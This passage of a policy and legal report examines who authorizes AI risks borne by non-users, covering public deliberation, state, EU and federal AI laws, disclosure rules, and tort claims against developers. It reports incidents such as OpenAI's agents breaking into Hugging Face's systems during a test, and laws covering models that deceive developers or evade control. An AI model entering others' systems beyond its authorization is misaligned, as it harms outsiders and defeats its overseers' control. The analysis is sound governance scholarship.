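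The same arithmetic also counts against vetoes. If a beneficial release needed the approval of ten regulators, each with an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, at least one would block it 65 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. They propose that people follow a shared procedure, such as an existing law or a majority vote, even when they privately disagree with the result.

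A vote among developers would reduce mistakes but give the public no say in the decision. It could also favor release. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who judged a project to be a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who can carry it out excludes them. For example, someone who thinks advanced AI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to run a company that builds it. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility of giving everyone affected a vote but leave the question open.

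National laws don't remove the curse completely either, because the country with the most favorable view of a release is the one most likely to allow it. Ackerman made the same point about towns in the remark about Belmont. A country may still do well to refuse a release, but it protects its residents much better if its neighbors agree to refuse too.

Deferring to the group can prevent worthwhile actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. Bostrom and colleagues answer that a wider electorate, including the public, might have supported him. Similarly, an AI developer that thinks its rivals are too cautious can put its case to the people who would bear the risk.

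### The case against democratic control

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* that more public participation in decisions about AI would be a mistake. The Odyssean Institute, which favors stronger participation, quotes his complaints that participation is "resource intensive", "morally myopic", and the wrong kind of response in both theory and practice. He also thinks it duplicates existing institutions, and he would rather make government agencies and other administrative bodies more democratic.

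The Cambridge review board gives some support to Himmelreich's complaint about resources. Many people with a second job or small children could not attend two meetings a week for four months, and a city that ran such a board for every new chatbot feature would soon run out of volunteers. But his preferred solution is compatible with the six questions, since none of them requires mass participation and an agency that answers to an elected parliament could satisfy them all. His case is strong against holding public meetings on minor matters such as a chatbot's tone, but much weaker against requiring public permission for a serious risk of death, as governments already do for nuclear reactors and new medicines.

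Another objection is that voters don't know enough. *Awareness and Support of Release of Genetically Modified "Sterile" Mosquitoes* (Ernst, Haenchen and colleagues, 2015) found that only half of the Key West community had heard about the proposed mosquito release, despite publicity and media attention. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows that when people vote independently, majority voting amplifies their tendency to be right or wrong, and the effect grows with the number of voters. If 101 people each have a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. If each has only a 45 percent chance, perhaps because they all saw the same misleading advertisement, the figure drops to about 16 percent.

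The best reply is the example of Cambridge, whose residents knew as little about microbiology as anyone until the city gave them time and witnesses. Public ignorance is therefore a reason to inform a representative panel properly before it decides, rather than leave the decision to a company with an interest in the answer. The panel's conclusions are still limited by the quality of the findings it sees.

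The remaining danger is capture, in which the party seeking permission gains control of the process that grants it. The activists in Cambridge suspected this. In Florida, supporters of the trial put up signs and sent mailers around the Keys. Campaigning is a normal part of democracy, and the opponents did it too, but AI companies could far outspend an average town. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue that the public needs ways to challenge decisions as well as take part in them. They stress the ability to organize, a separation of powers and access to independent information. For example, a residents' group could commission its own test of a model and take the result to a regulator that the developer doesn't fund. Capture would still be possible, but the losing side would have a way to expose it.

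A majority can't waive a minority's claims, and this is the deepest objection to democratic authorization. But authorization doesn't require waiving them. A legitimate government may sometimes override those claims for good reasons, as it does when it routes a road past someone's house, but it then owes the people affected protection and, if they are harmed, compensation. Van de Poel's conditions on vulnerability, fairness and repair serve this purpose.

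The reply works well for a cyberattack in which a dental practice loses its records, but it is much less convincing for a risk of killing a large part of the population, because nobody could compensate the dead. A country might require a two-thirds or three-quarters majority for such risks, but each increase lets a smaller group of objectors block a decision, which brings back part of the veto problem. A reasonable compromise is to require broader support as the possible harm becomes larger and less reversible, and to accept that some risks are too grave for any majority to impose.

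### Public input run by companies

Several AI companies have asked the public for advice. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, rank such exercises by how much power the company gives away. At level 0 the company decides alone, and at level 1 it consults the public but interprets the answers as it likes. At level 2 the public process produces a decision that takes effect unless the company vetoes it under rules set beforehand. At level 3 the company has no veto. At level 4 certain events, such as a planned release, trigger a binding process, and at level 5 the public also controls when and how such processes happen.

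In 2023, Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for its chatbot, Claude. It used an edited version of these principles to train a research model, and one of them to train a model it released. This was consultation, so it belongs at level 1. It fails nearly every question as an authorization of dangerous capabilities. The participants came from one country. They discussed how a chatbot should behave, not whether anyone should release a model that could help someone build weapons, and they had no power to stop a release. The Odyssean Institute also doubts that they had enough background knowledge, citing vague suggestions such as "AI should be more convenient".

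That same year, OpenAI ran a program that paid ten teams to test ways to collect public views. The Odyssean Institute objects that the program was purely advisory and had no connection to OpenAI's release decisions. The institute has an interest in finding fault with other methods of public deliberation because it promotes its own. But Cohen and Suzor make a similar criticism of company-run exercises in general. The company usually chooses the questions, and it decides which recommendations are feasible.

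It would be unfair to fault these exercises for not doing something they never attempted. They may have taught companies how to consult people well, and Ovadya and colleagues describe them as imperfect first steps. They become misleading only if a company cites them as permission to expose the public to a risk.

A company could go much further. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a public process at level 2 might decide whether to release a new model. At level 3, a panel could block a release outright. A panel drawn by lot from the whole world might represent the people exposed to a weapon better than any national parliament does. The panel would still need independent evidence, and Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding an organization to a process that leaves participants uninformed or is easy to manipulate.

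The panel would also need protection from the company. A company that can dissolve the panel after an unwelcome answer can still overrule it, whatever risk level the company announces. If a law or contract made the panel's refusal enforceable, the household with the endangered water supply could have some confidence that the refusal would still hold when the company was ready to launch.

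## Checking what current AI law authorizes, and on what information

At the end of 2026, the household with the endangered water supply has no panel whose refusal a developer must obey. It does have legislators and regulators, so the assessor has to find out what they have permitted. For each law, the assessor asks who decides how much risk to outsiders is acceptable, who can refuse a release, and what information the public can see.

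One hypothesis is that most of these laws require developers to write down and follow their own limits, but don't set any limits for them. If food safety worked this way, a restaurant would post its own rule about how long chicken may stay out of the fridge, and an inspector could fine it only for breaking that rule.

### Limits that developers write for themselves

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, fits the hypothesis closely. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risk, and how it reviews both before releasing a model. The developer must then follow the framework.

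The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons, certain crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. This definition sets a threshold for how severe the harm must be, but the statute sets no limit on how likely it can be before a developer has to hold a model back. Two developers could both comply even if one tolerated a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe and the other a one-in-a-million chance. A developer can also loosen its limit if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

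A California Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

New York came closer to setting a limit. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is vague, but the attorney general or a judge could have disagreed with the developer about what it meant. Hochul signed on condition that lawmakers amend the act, and the version she signed on March 27, 2026 closely tracks California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) repealed and replaced the original article.

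Under the new article, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, the developer again defines its own thresholds. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) differs slightly from the California text in requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. According to Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, the attorney general can seek penalties for violations, including a developer's breach of its own framework. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is less than three hours of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

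If a developer can be fined for breaking its own promises, a cautious lawyer may advise it to promise less, because a strict framework gives the attorney general more to enforce than a lax one. Publication works against this by letting customers and journalists compare frameworks and embarrass the company with the weakest.

Illinois also passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which explains a competing federal bill, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a closely related statute. That suggests a similar approach, but it doesn't establish who sets the acceptable risk in Illinois. An assessor should check the statute's wording on this point before relying on it.

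The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. Under its code of practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply, each signatory defines its own criteria for accepting a risk and commits not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. The developer therefore still proposes the limit, but the European Commission can judge whether the developer has met its legal duty. The act itself sets no maximum acceptable probability for an epidemic or a cyberattack.

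The White House accord of September 2026 leaves the most to the companies. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes its premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", then describes the controls and audits that companies should have. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports Senator Richard Blumenthal's objection that companies could simply stop being morally bound.

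| Instrument | Who sets the acceptable risk | Who can refuse a release | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The developer, subject to the Commission's judgment | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| California SB 53 | The developer | No state agency under this law | The framework, and a summary of test results at release |
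| New York RAISE Act, amended | The developer | No agency reviews the risk before release, but the developer must file a disclosure statement | The framework |
| White House accord | Each company | Only the company itself | Whatever the company publishes |

The hypothesis holds for California, New York and the accord, and partly for Europe. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give the best defense of this approach in *From Principles to Rules*. They recommend that governments begin with broad principles, such as a requirement that models be safe, and add specific rules as they learn more. Detailed rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, and developers are better placed than regulators to invent new safety practices.

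That supports letting developers design the tests, but only weakly supports letting them decide how much danger other people should bear. A structural engineer can calculate better than the tenants whether a balcony will hold, yet we don't let each engineer choose what chance of collapse is acceptable. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, and they want regulators and third parties to supervise compliance closely, so a law that adopted only the broad principles would leave out half of their proposal.

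### Who can refuse a release

A California developer publishes its report before or when it releases a new model, and no agency has to approve it. New York adds a filing requirement. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the costs. This requirement concerns paperwork and a fee rather than a safety test.

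The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so it has to find a reason to act. The Commission answers to an elected parliament, but that parliament represents only Europeans.

Vanguard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* attributes the interruption to export controls, which the government lifted on June 30. Congress had not written the law behind those controls for AI safety.

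The episode shows that the US government can quickly stop access to a model, but it is much weaker evidence that the government authorizes a model's risks whenever it does nothing. Export controls govern who abroad may receive a technology, while the household needs someone to decide whether a release is acceptable within the US. If officials never consider that question, their inaction doesn't mean they have accepted the risks.

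### Federal negotiations up to December 2026

Congress considered several ways to create a power to refuse but did not agree on one. The bill that Trahan's office summarized is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July with Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organizations, which are outside assessors licensed by a Commerce Department official. The assessors would judge whether a developer's precautions achieve an "acceptable" level of protection.

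The bill defines that level as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an external standard, so the bill departs from the hypothesis. But it repeats the total-benefits test, so the imaginary paperwork-saving model could pass even if all the deaths occurred in a few badly defended towns. A better definition would also require assessors to identify the most exposed groups and explain why the risk is acceptable to them.

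Under the same bill, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, a Reuters report of September 11, describes a broader "duty of care" that negotiators were considering, which would require companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government would gain power to block unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026),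 a second Reuters report, adds that the commerce secretary might demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products.

Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable. The answer would matter to the household because a duty of care might let an outside official reject a developer's limit even if the developer had followed it fully. But if "reasonable" came to mean whatever the leading companies already did, the industry would again be setting the limit.

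The talks soon stalled. Trump said existing powers were adequate. By late September, Republican Senator Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar had said there would be no committee action before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. It would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, but only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal body could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent threat to the department within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

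Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary acts first and a court can review the order, while Anthropic's draft bill keeps the model available until a judge agrees to suspend it. Requiring a judge's approval first protects developers from political or mistaken orders, which they have reason to worry about when a ban could cost them billions. But if an agent is already attacking hospitals, the attack can continue while the government prepares for court. A short emergency order with a hearing a few days later would better protect both the developer and the public.

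The word "imminent" is also difficult to apply. A judge can easily recognize an attack in progress, but weapons uplift may slightly raise the chance of an epidemic for years without an epidemic ever being about to happen. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which might be broad enough to include that kind of risk. A court would have to decide, perhaps after people had already downloaded the model.

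The November elections changed who would write the next version of the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill to add more incident reporting and new audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

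The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Under a summary that Trahan released on November 19, more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The industry prefers a single national standard because it is cheaper to follow. A single standard helps non-users only if it is at least as strong as the state rules it replaces, which are already modest.

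National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, the likely next chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, that calls for enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. The framework would come closest to requiring a decision in advance. But most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them. The country still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

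### What polls can and can't establish

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible.

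The institute also released a poll of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Five percent supported fast development without regulation. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about two percentage points, too small to explain the difference.

The wording is a bigger problem than the sample. The 64 percent includes both people who would accept superintelligence once it was proven safe and people who would never accept it. The question also concerned a possible future technology, and someone who opposes it may still want next month's model to find bugs in her company's software. Because the institute was campaigning for a prohibition, an assessor should look for similar results from pollsters with less stake in the result.

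The 2026 elections provide newer evidence, though of a different kind. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The poll leaves out children, foreigners and everyone else who didn't vote. It also combines AI and data centers in one question, so a voter angry about electricity bills would have given the same answer as one afraid of biological weapons.

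Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. Unlike exit poll answers, those votes could have legal effects, because voters were deciding on specific proposals and approving them changed the rules.

A poll can't authorize a release, even with perfect wording and 90 percent support. Respondents can't stop the developer, usually haven't seen its test results, and aren't accountable for the decision. For the same reasons, a poll showing public opposition doesn't prohibit a release. It does weaken a developer's claim that the public has quietly accepted the risk, and legislators can take it as a sign that their constituents may want a say.

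In a November 2025 interview on the CBS program *60 Minutes*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no one had elected him or Sam Altman to make such decisions, and that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making them. Amodei deserves credit for saying so, and he has supported regulation. But saying so doesn't give him the authority to make them, and Anthropic has continued to release models since.

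### What disclosure is for

Non-users don't accept a risk by being told about it, but they can use the information to vote, press a regulator to act, sue after an injury, or protect themselves. Each use requires different information at a different time.

Voters need an understandable account of a model's risks before the decision to release it becomes hard to reverse. California requires a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments no later than the model's release. If the summary appears on release day, people who read it may vote differently in two years, but they can't influence whether that model comes out.

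Secrecy can also keep voters from judging their legislators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, criticize nine forums that Senator Chuck Schumer organized for senators in 2023, in which technology executives took part but which neither the press nor the public could watch. They argue that any AI risks senators learn of should be in the public record. If a senator hears a frightening finding in private and then votes against new rules, voters can't know what the senator chose to ignore.

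A regulator needs more detail than a voter and may be able to use information that would be dangerous to publish. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. This would be sensible if the office could order a developer to stop, but the provisions on these summaries don't give it that power.

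A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no one died, and the known damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. A developer might not have to report a similar breach unless the agents deceived it in the way the statute describes. Even when the law requires a report, the developer sends it to the authorities and has no general duty to tell the victim.

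An injured person who sues needs to know which model was involved and what its developer knew. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must explain the removals and keep the full versions for five years. A court might be able to order a developer to produce the full versions.

People need the most specific information, and need it quickly, to protect themselves. Hugging Face's advice to replace access keys was useful because readers could act on it that afternoon. If the household were told that a model "may increase cyber risk to critical infrastructure", it could do little except store water. The water company could use a description of the flaw in its control system, so a developer protects the household better by telling the company.

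At a Senate hearing, Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, urged the government and companies to tell the public more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. That would help all these groups, but some of the details could also help an attacker.

### Lessons from chemical plants

American law has faced this conflict before. In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, most of whom had no part in running the plant. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which required companies to tell local emergency planners and fire departments about hazardous chemicals on their sites. It also required many factories to report their toxic releases each year for a public database.

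The law also let a company keep a chemical's exact identity secret if it was a genuine trade secret, but a doctor treating an exposed patient could still obtain it. Congress thus made the information available to some people who needed it without making it public.

The most sensitive information came from a later law, the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. They led regulators to require plants to describe a worst-case accident, including how far a toxic cloud could travel and how many people lived within reach. As the government prepared to put these scenarios online in the late 1990s, security officials warned that terrorists could search them for the deadliest target. Congress restricted access in 1999.

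Under the resulting rules, people can read the scenarios in federal reading rooms. Visitors have to show identification and may take notes but not make copies. They can see information on up to ten plants a month, as well as any plants that could affect the area where they live or work. These limits make it harder to compile a national list of targets while still letting people learn about plants near them.

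The restriction burdens neighbors. A mother with two jobs may never get to a reading room during office hours, and if she does, she can't take a copy of the scenario to a town meeting. The restriction also covers whether the cloud could reach residents' homes, which may be what they most want to know.

A chemical plant endangers the people who live near it, but an AI model can endanger a household on another continent, so the government can't decide who may read a file by checking who lives nearby. An attacker could also use the full record of a weapons test on an AI model differently from a chemical plant's worst-case scenario, which would help him choose a target, because he might learn from the test record how to carry out an attack.

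This second difference makes some AI disclosure easier, because a company can often publish its conclusion about a risk without explaining how to cause the harm. Anthropic published its view that Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert weapons team, but it didn't publish instructions for making a weapon. The conclusion alone might tempt a hostile state to steal the model, but voters can't judge whether a company should build such a model if they don't know it exists.

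### Early access for defenders

A developer can also help likely victims by giving them the model before attackers can use it. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release and offered it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing. These organizations, which included large technology companies and groups that maintain widely used software, were to find and fix flaws before models with similar abilities became common.

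Early access has an advantage over a reading room because defenders who have the model can search their own systems for flaws that nobody has described. Hugging Face's trouble with commercial safeguards during its investigation shows why trusted defenders may need fewer restrictions than ordinary customers.

A small water company without the staff to use the model needs a tested repair from its supplier more than it needs access to the model. A fair program would therefore count how many exposed systems were repaired as well as how many organizations received access.

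Each additional recipient also creates another chance of theft or misuse. Keeping the group small reduces that danger, but leaves more people unprotected and can give the chosen companies an advantage over their competitors. A developer that chooses the recipients alone may favor its customers. A public agency could check whether hospitals and utilities were getting help, though it would need expertise that many agencies lack.

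### Deciding who should receive each finding

An assessor can sort findings by asking what a recipient could do with them, and what an attacker could do with the same details.

| Finding | Who should receive it | Cost of that choice |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's limit, the estimated chance and size of harm, and the uncertainty | The public, before release | May attract thieves or cause unnecessary alarm |
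| Test methods that could teach an attack, and known ways around safeguards | Regulators and independent evaluators, in confidence | The public has to trust people whose work it can't check |
| A flaw in a particular control system | Its supplier and operators first, then the public after repairs | People outside the first group remain exposed without knowing it |
| Evidence that an agent entered someone's system | The owner and affected account holders immediately, and the regulator | Early warnings may be wrong or incomplete |
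| Incidents and near misses | The regulator in detail, with regular public summaries that name the developer | Companies may hesitate to record embarrassing events |

The requirement in the last row goes beyond SB 53. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish annual reports with anonymized and combined information. Anonymity may encourage companies to be candid, as confidential reporting does among pilots, but a voter who learns that there were nine incidents can't tell whether one company caused eight of them. Naming developers would help the public hold them responsible. Companies would then have more to lose by reporting, so a regulator would need real penalties for concealment.

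Confidentiality is safest for the public when someone other than the developer can challenge it. Otherwise, a company could leave an unwelcome result out of its public summary by labeling it a security risk. An independent evaluator with the full file could check whether the summary was fair, and a judge could settle disputes in private. This would take time and might occasionally delay a release.

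It would still be hard to decide whether to disclose some findings. Suppose a developer discovers that its model can disable a widely used water control system, and the supplier needs six months to repair every installation. Publishing the flaw would endanger towns still waiting for the repair, but keeping it secret would prevent their residents from objecting to the model's release. The developer could tell the supplier and regulator everything, tell the public that it had found a serious infrastructure risk, and restrict the model until the repairs were finished. The developer would lose six months of sales, and some legitimate users would have to wait.

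## Checking whether an injured non-user can win damages

If an attacker exploits that flaw before the supplier repairs it and the household falls ill, it is too late to object to the release, but the household may still be able to win damages. Tort law lets people sue over wrongful injuries even if they never had a contract with whoever caused them. The household can therefore sue a developer whose terms of service it has never seen, just as a pedestrian can sue a driver she has never met.

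Winning damages wouldn't show that the developer had been entitled to create the danger. A court that makes a driver pay for someone's broken leg hasn't given him permission to injure people. But a developer that expects to pay for harm to non-users has a reason to prevent it.

### Why bystanders can sue

In March 1962, Sandra Elmore and her husband bought a Rambler station wagon in California. Six weeks later, a driver behind her saw sparks under the car, as if a large piece of metal had hit the road. The Rambler swerved onto the wrong side and struck Anna May Waters's vehicle. An engineer believed that the drive shaft had come loose. Both women sued the manufacturer and the dealer, but the trial judge threw out their cases before the jury could decide them.

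California already held manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but Waters had neither bought nor used the Rambler. In 1965, the scholars who compiled the leading summary of American tort law knew of no case that had applied strict liability for such a person. The California Supreme Court's *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969) gave both women another chance at trial. The court held that "if anything, bystanders should be entitled to greater protection" than buyers and users when the injury is foreseeable. A buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker, but someone in the opposite lane usually can't.

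The household is in Waters's position because it can't inspect a chatbot or choose which one the stranger two towns away will use. But Elmore's rule covers only defective products, and AI developers dispute that a chatbot is a product.

### Why the user's acceptance of risk doesn't bind anyone else

Under the doctrine of assumption of risk, a person who knowingly accepts a danger may lose the right to sue over it, or may recover less. A baseball fan hit by a foul ball often can't sue the stadium, but a passerby hit outside has not accepted that risk, and the terms on the fan's ticket don't change that.

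Two lawsuits over the deaths of a mother and son show how this could matter for AI. Police said Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) adds that the suit names Sam Altman and OpenAI's employees and investors. Soelberg's estate sued separately over his suicide.

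If a user's estate sues, OpenAI can argue that the user misused the product, as it did in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's claim that his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" and other improper use caused or contributed to the harm. Any misuse of ChatGPT was Soelberg's, not his mother's, and his agreement to the terms couldn't waive her claim. OpenAI could still argue that he, not ChatGPT, caused her death.

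Both cases are at an early stage. In February, the California Superior Court grouped the Adams suit with other ChatGPT cases (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In April, a federal judge refused to pause the suit by Soelberg's estate while the state case went ahead (Daily Journal, 2026). Neither order decided whether OpenAI was at fault.

### Three kinds of claim

An injured non-user can sue for negligence, a defective product, or harm from an abnormally dangerous activity, and often for more than one at once. The rule on dangerous activities grew out of *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbor's coal mine. American courts now apply it mainly to activities, such as blasting, that few people carry out and that remain very dangerous even when everyone takes care.

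| Claim | What the injured person must prove | If a user misused the model | If an agent acted without authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer took too little care, which caused the harm | The developer should have guarded against the user's crime | The developer should have tested, watched or confined the agent better |
| Product liability | The model was a product with a defect that caused the harm | The developer can reply that the model worked and the user abused it | Entering a stranger's system looks like a defect, but the model must usually be on the market |
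| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity was uncommon and very dangerous even with reasonable care | Weak, because the danger came through somebody else's crime | Better, especially for tests of hacking skill |

American courts have generally refused to treat making and selling guns as abnormally dangerous, because the danger comes from what buyers do with them. A developer sued over a user's cyberattack would make the same argument. The argument would be less convincing if the developer had switched off an agent's safeguards and told it to hack, because that is closer to blasting than to selling a gun. A court might still say that negligence is the right claim, because better containment would have stopped the agent from getting out.

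Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call. Under that rule, the household would not have to prove what a careful AI company would have done, which is expensive when the developer has most of the evidence and expertise.

### Duty to people outside the transaction

A negligence claim fails if the defendant owed the injured person no duty of care, and people usually have no duty to stop one adult from attacking another. But in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take reasonable steps to protect that person. A patient at a university clinic had told his psychologist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and he later did.

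The families of victims of a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are trying to establish a similar duty for OpenAI. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there, six of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI's safety system had flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence, and the company closed the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted the shooter got around the ban with a second account.

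OpenAI now faces 41 suits over the shooting, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The mother of an injured girl says 12 employees wanted to do so. OpenAI says the case didn't meet its threshold for notifying the police. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, also denied that public relations played any part in such decisions.

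Mark Stacey, whose wife died, relies on the duty to protect third parties. OpenAI answers, correctly, that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, but a court could still find that a trained reviewer who reads a credible threat is in much the same position as a therapist who hears one. The better argument for OpenAI is that many users write violent fiction or say things they don't mean, so a duty to report every alarming sentence would send police to the homes of many harmless people. A duty that began only when a human reviewer judged a threat credible would avoid most of those visits. Companies might then hire fewer reviewers, however, unless courts also required them to look for threats.

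Plaintiffs can avoid part of this dispute by suing over what the developer did instead of what it failed to report. The family of Tiru Chabba, one of two men killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleges negligent entrustment in its suit against OpenAI, according to CampusIDNews' *OpenAI facing lawsuits following Florida State dining hall shooting*. People bring the same claim against someone who lends a car to an obvious drunk, and it requires the lender to have had some reason for suspicion. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

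When an agent breaks into an outsider's system on its own, the developer can't as easily argue that it merely failed to control somebody else. It may owe outsiders a duty of care over its own agent, as a circus owes its neighbors a duty of care over its elephant. If a customer was running the agent, the customer may owe a duty too, and the injured person can sue both.

### Breach and defect

To prove negligence, the injured person must next show that the developer fell below the standard of a careful company. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs need the chat history because it shows what OpenAI could have noticed. OpenAI says that use of the account fell from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. OpenAI has asked the court to keep the full history sealed, partly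 to protect the Canadian police investigation. The province and school district object that sealing it would hide more than 4,000 pages, and propose blacking out only the sensitive parts.

In a product claim, the court examines the product's design instead of the company's conduct. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, alleges in the Florida State suit that ChatGPT "either defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognize the threat. She may have to show that a feasible alternative design would have worked better. A filter that blocked every question about guns would also block questions from hunters and crime novelists, so the court would have to weigh the lives it might save against the loss of legitimate uses.

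An agent's attack on a stranger's computers is easier to call a defect, since no ordinary customer wants that. But the Hugging Face break-in would have been a weak product liability case. In Elmore, the court relied on an earlier ruling that makes a manufacturer strictly liable for a defective "article he places on the market" that injures a human being. OpenAI's agents were in a test, and the known damage was to computers. Hugging Face would probably have needed to claim negligence, and could have pointed to the warning signs that OpenAI had missed.

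### Causation and the user's crime

A civil claimant usually has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's wrong. The size of the uplift can therefore decide the case. Let *p*₀ be an attacker's chance of success without the model and *p*₁ the chance with it. The share of successful attacks that happened because of the model is

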